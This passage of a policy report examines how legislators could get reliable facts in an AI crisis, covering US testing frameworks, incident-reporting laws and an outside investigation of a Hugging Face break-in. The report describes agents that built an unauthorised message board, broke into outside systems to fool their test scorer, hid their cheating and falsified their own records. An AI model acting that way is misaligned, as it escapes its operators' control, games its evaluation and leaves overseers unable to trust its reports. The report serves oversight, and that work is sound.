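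The Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part in the framework, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That would matter if a crisis involved one of the advanced Chinese models, many of which are open. But CAISI or a congressional contractor could download an open model and test it without asking anyone.

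Officials finished the White House's framework for testing AI models in August but kept it secret, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

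By then the administration had already shown that it could use the word "voluntary" loosely. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Perez writes that the government cited a way round the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. The two sides negotiated privately for 18 days before the department lifted the restrictions.

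An institute free to speak to Congress could have tested Anthropic's reply by trying the same requests on rival companies' public models, which should take days at most. If those models gave similar help, the restriction was doing little for security, and if they refused, the government's case was stronger. CAISI was poorly placed to volunteer the answer because it belongs to the department that imposed the restriction. Lutnick himself signed the letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

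OpenAI had a similar experience two weeks later. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The delay lasted 12 days, well within the 30 days the order allows for a review. It is unclear what happens if officials want longer, which is one of the questions in Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*.

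### The senators' letter and the NSA

In August five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain its approach. One of them, Mark Warner, is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and has better access to secrets than nearly anyone else in Congress. Their letter, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), calls the approach "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" and warns that it could push customers towards Chinese models. The senators accepted that the government might have been responding to real dangers.

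They asked nine questions and gave the administration 30 days to answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Several concerned basic facts about who was in charge:

- which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risk, and what CAISI and the NSA each do
- what standard a model must fail before the government restricts it
- whether outside experts can take part in the tests
- what legal authority officials rely on when they ask a company, even informally, to change a model

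The letter went to six officials in four parts of the executive. If Warner had to ask in public which agencies were doing the testing, an ordinary member would have little chance of judging a briefing based on that testing. The framework was still unpublished when the deadline passed in early September.

The letter mentioned the NSA only in a list of agencies. Four months later VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows their release. The administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and nobody outside seems to know which ones or why. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret system of regulation, though he thinks it looks like sensible planning. He also says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous behaviour.

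If that is right, the NSA would supply much of the technical evidence in an AI crisis. Congress would find it hard to check that evidence, because the NSA can classify its results and GAO cannot compel agencies to disclose intelligence. Some secrecy is reasonable, as it was with the encryption warning. But disclosing which models the government held back, when, and on what legal basis would give an attacker very little, and would let a committee see whether officials treated all companies alike.

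The NSA's testing is also closely connected to the president's own policymaking. In October, Trump chose Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If this group recommended an emergency power and the NSA briefed Congress on the need for it, Clayton would oversee both the recommendation and the evidence.

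The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is strongly critical of Trump, says the result is effectively a licensing system. It worries that a president could approve a favoured company's model and hold back a competitor's without publishing a reason. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called the process "almost vibes-based". Without published standards, Congress cannot easily tell whether these critics are right.

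### Pressure on the institutes

CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired, The Daily Signal reported. Fall resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has been filling in since July. The department did not say publicly that it dropped Burns over any finding, and he might have faced fair questions about testing his former employer Anthropic. But an acting head with another full-time job is not in a strong position to contradict a cabinet secretary.

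Its mission has also changed. In June 2025 the administration took "Safety" out of the centre's name. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The administration renamed it again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. That role gives the centre some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

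ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, raises the most serious doubts. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Even if it did, the centre's briefings to Congress would not be more independent.

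The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is limited by its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute has, according to ABC News. OpenAI and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, have both asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The think tank's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) also urged that CAISI's mission be protected from political turnover. Because conservatives and a leading developer both favour a stronger CAISI, Congress might find it easier to strengthen the centre than to revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

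The British institute has more money and publishes more, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American officials had reviewed them, an obstacle that Parliament cannot remove. The reason given was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

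The request was to let the United States go first, which is much less than a permanent ban. But a new model is most likely to surprise people in its first weeks, when members of Parliament who ask their institute about it might learn that nobody there has seen it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether the secret American framework forbids companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

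### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has gone further in separating expert warnings from official ones. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must have no ties to AI developers that would compromise their independence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects them. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They don't need the Office's permission to send an alert, but the alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern.

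The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has similar powers when a developer refuses. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, though the Commission may decline.

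The alert is less useful to a legislature because it goes to the executive. The Act does not require the panel to send a copy to the European Parliament, and it sets no deadline for the Commission to act on a warning. If the Commission were exaggerating or ignoring a danger, members of the Parliament might not find out that the panel disagreed. Sending the alert to a parliamentary committee at the same time would fix this and take no longer. A group of part-time experts would probably still need several days to write and agree on a reasoned alert.

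### Making a briefing worth more

Legislatures could make briefings from an institute more reliable without moving the institute out of the executive. The estimates below assume that lawmakers have five days to decide and that the rules are already in force.

| Design | What lawmakers would gain | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to brief named committees within 48 hours | The testers' first findings, even if the executive would rather wait | Takes perhaps half a day of the testers' time; no delay to the vote |
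| Right to send findings without a minister's approval | A text that the minister has not edited | Saves days, possibly weeks |
| Fixed term for the head | A head who is harder to dismiss for an unwelcome finding | None |
| Publication of dissent | Any tester's disagreement, with the reasons | A few hours |
| Legal right to test a model | Evidence even if the developer refuses | Saves negotiating time, unless the developer goes to court |
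| Outside panel that can alert lawmakers | A warning from people the executive does not manage | Several days, but it can work alongside the others |

A duty to brief has precedents. US agencies, for example, must notify Congress of a major breach of their own computer systems within seven days. An AI emergency would need a shorter limit, counted from when the executive asks for a power, so that the executive cannot delay the briefing until after the vote. The law should name the committees to be briefed and include their senior minority members. Otherwise the executive could choose to brief the legislators friendliest to it, as it can with intelligence.

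A deadline alone might only bring members the official account sooner. Written testimony from executive agencies normally goes through the White House budget office before Congress sees it. Congress has exempted some officials, including the National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the tax agency but reports to Congress without prior review by the agency's head, the Treasury or the budget office. Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, can report an especially serious problem to the department's head, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments. For an AI institute, a one-day limit would be more suitable. Classified findings could go to the intelligence committees at the same time.

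The institute should also be able to start work without waiting for a minister to ask. The risk of waiting became clear in Britain in September 2022, when Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official economic forecasts, had sent the new chancellor a draft forecast and offered to update it. The office had the staff and data to do so, but the chancellor controlled the timing. He did not ask for an update, and Parliament got no forecast alongside the tax cuts.

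That office has better protection in other respects, because the House of Commons Treasury Committee must agree before the government can appoint or dismiss its head. Parliament could give a committee the same veto over the head of the AI Security Institute. A fixed term in the United States might provide less protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. A fixed term would still be worth having, because a president would have to dismiss the head openly and accept the political consequences, but Congress should not rely on it alone.

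Publishing dissent would be the easiest change. The centrifuge experts' objection reached Congress before the Iraq vote, but most of their argument was deep in a long document. An institute could give any tester who disagrees with a finding half a page at the front of the briefing. Some staff would hesitate to use it for fear of harming their careers, and an institute with only a handful of specialists could not hide who wrote an unsigned note. Members would still have a chance to learn that the experts disagreed and what they disagreed about.

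None of these changes would help much if the institute had never seen the model. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a decision to stop an AI system must rest on. Developers would then have to give CAISI evidence that they now share voluntarily. The right would help the British institute less, because a developer in California might obey the White House before it obeyed Parliament. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but companies might then release their models there later or not at all.

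Such laws would take months to draft and pass, too long for a crisis that began next week. A committee could still learn more from a briefing under existing rules by asking which version of the model the institute had tested and for how long, which tests the developer or the government had ruled out, whether any tester disagreed, and who outside the institute had changed the text. If the briefers would not answer the last question, members should treat the briefing as part of the official account.

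## Would mandatory incident reports give legislators the facts?

A government testing institute can brief lawmakers only on what it has tested or heard about. An incident-reporting law requires a developer to report a serious AI failure or misuse to an authority within a set time.

Lawmakers would have learned very little about the Hugging Face break-in from the reporting rules in force in July 2026. California's emergency office decided that the state's rule did not apply, and reports under all the main AI rules go to executive agencies first. Congress has better arrangements for hacked federal computers and nuclear accidents, and it could adapt them for AI. Even then, a report would mostly give members an early warning and a dated statement to hold the developer to, and somebody would still have to check that statement.

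### How California's duty works

California passed the first such law in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025. The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results.
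2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the triggers therefore require either physical harm or a risk of disaster.

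The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not include logs or explain the cause. The developer may correct the report later but does not have to.

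Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass a report to the Legislature, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

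If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. A "large" developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller developers of equally large models have the same duty to report, but this penalty does not apply to them.

The law also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California. If Congress created a federal system and Cal OES accepted it, state legislators could get less information than they do now.

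### What each legislature would see

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter deadline, and lawmakers amended its definitions in 2026 to follow California's closely. Illinois has also enacted an incident reporting requirement, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the American state laws.

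| Rule | In effect from | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | What the legislature sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; police or another authority for the 24-hour notice | A copy if officials choose to send one; a yearly anonymous summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A yearly report |
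| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No copy for the European Parliament |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example discovers on Monday that its system has escaped, and lawmakers must vote by Friday. California's ordinary report would be due 11 days after the vote, and the EU's on Saturday. New York's would be due on Thursday, but it would go to a financial regulator. The rules also differ on whether the escape would have to be reported. The European code expressly covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company, but in California the developer could argue that it didn't have to report the escape because nobody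 had yet been hurt.

### The July incident under these rules

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told a state legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, found that three of the four categories did not apply but that the fourth, on deception, might.

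There is a case for the fourth, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and the company had designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than deception. But a developer would also have to accept that the episode showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and its lawyers could easily disagree. The table is based on the assumption that the reporting deadline runs from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

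| Rule | Would it have applied? | Report due | What lawmakers would have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Cal OES said no | 4 August, if it had applied | At best, a copy of a short statement |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | 23 July, if it had been in force and the incident had counted | Nothing directly |
| EU code | Arguably, but it is unclear how far it covers unreleased models | 25 July | Nothing |
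| US duty to notify Congress of major federal breaches | No, because Hugging Face is a private company | None | Nothing |

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. A report filed on time would probably have repeated that announcement, because the fuller account came out only on 26 August, 37 days after the reporting period began.

Lawmakers would have gained much more from a reporting trigger that did not depend on harm. In October 2026 three federal agencies, including the NSA and the standards agency NIST, published voluntary guidance on what developers should do when their agents misbehave. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The message board that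 OpenAI's agents set up in May appears to fit this definition. A duty to report such incidents within 72 hours could have produced a report about six weeks before the break-in, if the staff who noticed the board had understood what it meant.

OpenAI, which once opposed California's SB 53, has asked the state to strengthen it. The company wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring duty would help, because developers can only report what they notice. But SB 53's definition of a model is not limited to released ones, and its report form already includes a question about internal use. The bigger obstacle in July was the amount of harm the law requires before an incident must be reported.

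OpenAI proposes requiring reports of conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the message board or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems in June.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Newsom should have signed his stronger 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. That bill had a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the incidents it covered included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The July incident would have fit that wording more easily, though lawyers could still have argued about how much the risk had increased.

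### Reports that go to Congress

A 2014 information-security law requires an agency to notify several named House and Senate committees within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a "major incident" has occurred. The agency must send more information as it learns it. Its annual report must also describe the threat, the weaknesses involved, the effects, and how the agency detected and responded to the attack.

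The seven days can start long after an agency first notices a problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, noticed unusual activity in its email system on 11 February 2025. It notified Congress of a major incident on 8 April, 56 days later, after reviewing how serious the breach was. The duty to notify also covers only the government's own systems. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing in May and August 2026. The department said the model never compromised its systems, so the law probably didn't require it to notify Congress.

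The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and many users of radioactive material, requires reactor operators to notify it within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various lesser events. A 1974 law requires the commission to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress, meaning events it considers significant for public health or safety. Each entry gives the event's date, place, nature, cause and probable consequences, and the action taken to prevent a repeat.

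The NRC's criteria include major damage to essential safety equipment, even if no radiation escapes. This kind of rule covers cases in which nobody is hurt, such as the damage workers found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a liner less than a centimetre thick.

Congress now receives reports on abnormal occurrences only once a year, which would be too slow for an emergency, but the law also requires the NRC to publish the basic facts of each occurrence within 15 days of learning of it. The NRC writes these reports itself, and its inspectors at the plants can check the operator's account. None of the AI rules provides for anything similar at a developer's offices.

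An AI law could combine features of the information-security and nuclear laws. Like the information-security law, it would name the committees to be notified, set a short deadline and require updates. It would also adopt the nuclear law's standard list of facts, its attention to damaged safeguards, and its requirement for a report written by someone other than the company. The developer could send its first notice to the agency and the committees at the same time, which would add almost no work and would stop the executive branch from deciding whether Congress saw it. The agency would report on the cause once its inspectors had findings.

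### Wrong, late and incomplete reports

A developer's first report may be wrong even if it is honest. On the morning of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor relied on the operator's account and told reporters that everything was under control. By the afternoon, he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. In an AI crisis, legislators might cast an irreversible vote before the first report is corrected.

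The usual remedy is to require reports in stages. Under the European code, developers submit an initial report, an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Four weeks is much too long for a legislature facing a vote on emergency powers. A developer could instead send daily updates until the vote, marking what it had confirmed, what it only suspected and what it had changed since the previous update. Writing them would take time from people trying to contain the incident, so each update should probably be no more than a page.

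Late discovery is harder to fix. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the delay after detection. SB 53's deadline also runs from discovery, although an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as 15 days from the incident. A reader of that analysis would have expected much faster reports than the law requires.

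A developer with something to hide could also say as little as possible. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a developer could omit a lot from a four-item report without lying. Hoefer notes that the most useful reports are also the most dangerous to the company, because they may show what engineers knew and when. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want that information.

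Under the European code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. American aviation rules go further, in that pilots who promptly report an unintentional safety violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the matter involves an accident or a crime. An AI law could offer similar protection for near misses that a developer reported quickly. The protection should cover only the report, so that investigators could still use the logs and other evidence. Extending it to serious incidents would be harder to justify, since a company could then escape liability for real harm by reporting it.

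### Near misses and small incidents

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU regime. It found that neither required reports of near misses or had a way to add up related incidents that were too small to report individually.

The second omission matters a good deal for the July incident. An unauthorised message board, an unexpected internet connection and a few suspicious log-ins might each look minor, but reported together they would have suggested that agents were steadily getting out of their test environment.

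If the trigger is too broad, committees could instead receive more reports than they can read. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues, and large developers run far more tests than that. Developers could list most near misses in a monthly table for the agency and committee staff, and send an immediate notice only if an agent had crossed a security boundary, deceived its monitors or reached an outside system.

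Two federal proposals would cover more than incidents that caused harm. The Office of Rep. Moran's draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) includes cases in which only luck or a third party's actions prevented serious harm to national security or public safety. The July intrusion might qualify if the potential harm was serious enough, because Hugging Face's own staff stopped it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour reporting deadline, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and three of its four reporting triggers require no harm.

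Writing a workable definition of a reportable incident can take years. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents. Four years later the government still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress could save time by writing the main reporting triggers into the law itself, using the control-incident definition that federal agencies have already published.

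### Keeping the evidence

A short report is much more useful if the evidence behind it survives. SB 53 does not require companies to preserve an incident's logs. It does require them to keep the unredacted versions of certain published documents for five years, but those would not help anyone reconstruct an escape. The European code calls for developers to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. Perez surveyed 40 legal instruments on AI and found none that fully specified what a developer must preserve when somebody stops a system.

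The October guidance calls for preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs, but it is voluntary. A law could require the developer to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, before it has decided whether the incident is reportable. The duty should cover:

- agents' transcripts, network records and the exact version of the model
- the test's instructions and scoring rules
- internal messages about warnings and decisions to continue
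- relevant records held by cloud companies and other contractors

Destroying documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry is already a crime, but routine deletion before an inquiry opens generally isn't. The Philadelphia tip went undetected for about two months, by which time a company that normally deletes logs after 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones. Developers would therefore also have to keep logs of agents' activity for a minimum period. Six months would have covered both the Philadelphia tip and the whole Hugging Face incident.

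A long retention period has drawbacks because the logs may contain customers' private information and a large store of them would attract hackers. Congress could reduce both problems by limiting the longer period to logs of internal tests and of agents that can act on outside systems.

Preservation can start within hours and doesn't require the committee to see the files. The developer could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the saved files and send it to the committee on the first day. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would reveal nothing about the files' contents but would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. If the committee obtained the logs in March, its staff could confirm that nobody had edited them since that day, but not that the agents had recorded everything truthfully.

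### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Keeping incident reports confidential prevents them from helping attackers, but under SB 53 it also lets officials decide whether legislators see them. Sending a confidential copy to the chair and senior minority member of a named committee would protect the details almost as well. The agency could also publish a shorter notice with the company's name, the date of the incident, and whether it was over. If the executive classified the full report, the committee would need staff with security clearances to read it.

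Whistleblowers can take as little as a day to reveal an incident that a company has failed to report. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But the protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

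An engineer who ran the July test might therefore have fallen outside SB 53's protections. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, including those who testify at a public hearing, if they reasonably believe they are revealing a legal violation. But if an incident isn't reportable, the company may break no law by staying silent about it, so the engineer would take a larger risk by speaking. A better rule would protect any employee or contractor who gave a designated committee information about a control incident. Committee staff would still have to check the claim, since a whistleblower may know only part of the story or have a grievance.

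### The SAFE AI Act and existing law

On 19 November 2026 two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the main elements:

- developers of the most advanced models would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents
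- the government could impose civil penalties for violations
- it would have "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger
- states could set stricter rules

Johnson adds that companies would also have to disclose how they use AI to carry out research and development autonomously.

The announcement does not include a deadline for companies to report or identify who would receive the reports, and the sponsors were still asking for comments on the text. They could require the developer's incident report and the executive's reasons for using the emergency authority to reach named committees within 24 hours of its use. Congress would then have two written accounts to compare before deciding whether to extend the order.

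Leaving room for stricter state laws also matters. An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal incident reporting with a three-year restriction on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do.

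Some members doubt that Congress needs a new law. At the House hearing in December, the Republican Eric Burlison said he first wanted to know where existing laws, such as those against computer fraud and theft, were inadequate. He also asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said at the same hearing that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, should use the powers they have.

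California's attorney general investigated and sued OpenAI without needing a new reporting law, which shows that existing powers can work. He opened the investigation in September and served the company with an investigative subpoena around the start of October, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he sued on 16 November, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

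The federal computer-fraud law is a weaker tool in these cases because it requires specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, Johnson reports, and in many of the agents' hacks no human had asked for a break-in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the law to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. That could encourage better security, but it would also give companies a strong reason to say less in incident reports.

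Existing law is better at deciding who should pay than at informing an urgent vote. California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the attorney general could investigate only because the incident was already public. Burlison's worry about slow regulation is reasonable, since the 2022 cyber rules are unfinished, but it is mainly an argument for a short law that leaves little to later rulemaking. Congress could require companies to send a first notice within 72 hours of any control incident, copy it to named committees, and stop deleting records immediately. It could leave the harder questions about safety standards for another bill.

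## Can independent investigators and red teams test the official account?

An incident notice is the developer's own account, so someone else has to test it. Investigators can use logs, transcripts and interviews to establish what happened. A red team can show what a system can do, such as break into a company's network, but not what it did during the incident.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn. Three specialists gave a different explanation of the agents' motive than OpenAI did, and discovered that agents had falsified some of their own records. But they worked on OpenAI's terms and published four weeks after they started. Congress could guarantee access by law, but if a vote were five days away, investigators would probably have time to establish little more than the basic facts.

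### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July 2026, eight days after it admitted that its models were responsible. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They began at OpenAI's offices that evening and planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice because the investigators could not tell how much of the evidence they had seen. The table follows the timeline that Wijk and colleagues published.

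| Visit | Evidence OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message-board record came late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and more answers from staff | How agents reasoned and what they wrote to each other, but from a minority of the activity |
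| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | A nearly complete sequence of events, and the discovery of falsified records |

The second and third visits differed mainly in who had chosen the transcripts. OpenAI had picked the early ones by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out what was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger scale and concluded that the early transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the board. When the investigators ran their check again, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity.

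In all, the investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to help them read the material. They could not question the unreleased model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

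The investigation's seven agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and response were.

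OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The company could remove any non-public information from their report except the terms of the engagement. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. It also cut some details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators stated that the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after hearing OpenAI's comments.

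### Two reports on the same day

Both reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job, but readers can compare the two.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Effect on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, with about 95% and 5% of the agents | Confirmed, with figures |
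| When did the attack on Hugging Face end? | 13 July | 13 July | Confirmed |
| How did agents organise? | Through an unauthorised message board | About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack; one agent handed out hundreds of assignments | Added detail |
| Why did they attack? | To solve their test tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it | Changed |
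| What warnings did OpenAI have? | Activity from May onwards, and alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Outside the agreed scope | Not checked |
| What happened to OpenAI's own systems afterwards? | Agents gained wider control on 19 July | Outside the agreed scope | Not checked |

The change in motive matters to anyone writing a law. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers. They kept going for days because they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Guarding the answers better would therefore address only part of the danger. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require, which means many agents could pass only by cheating. A legislator who knew this would ask how developers design and score their tests, as well as how securely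 they run them.

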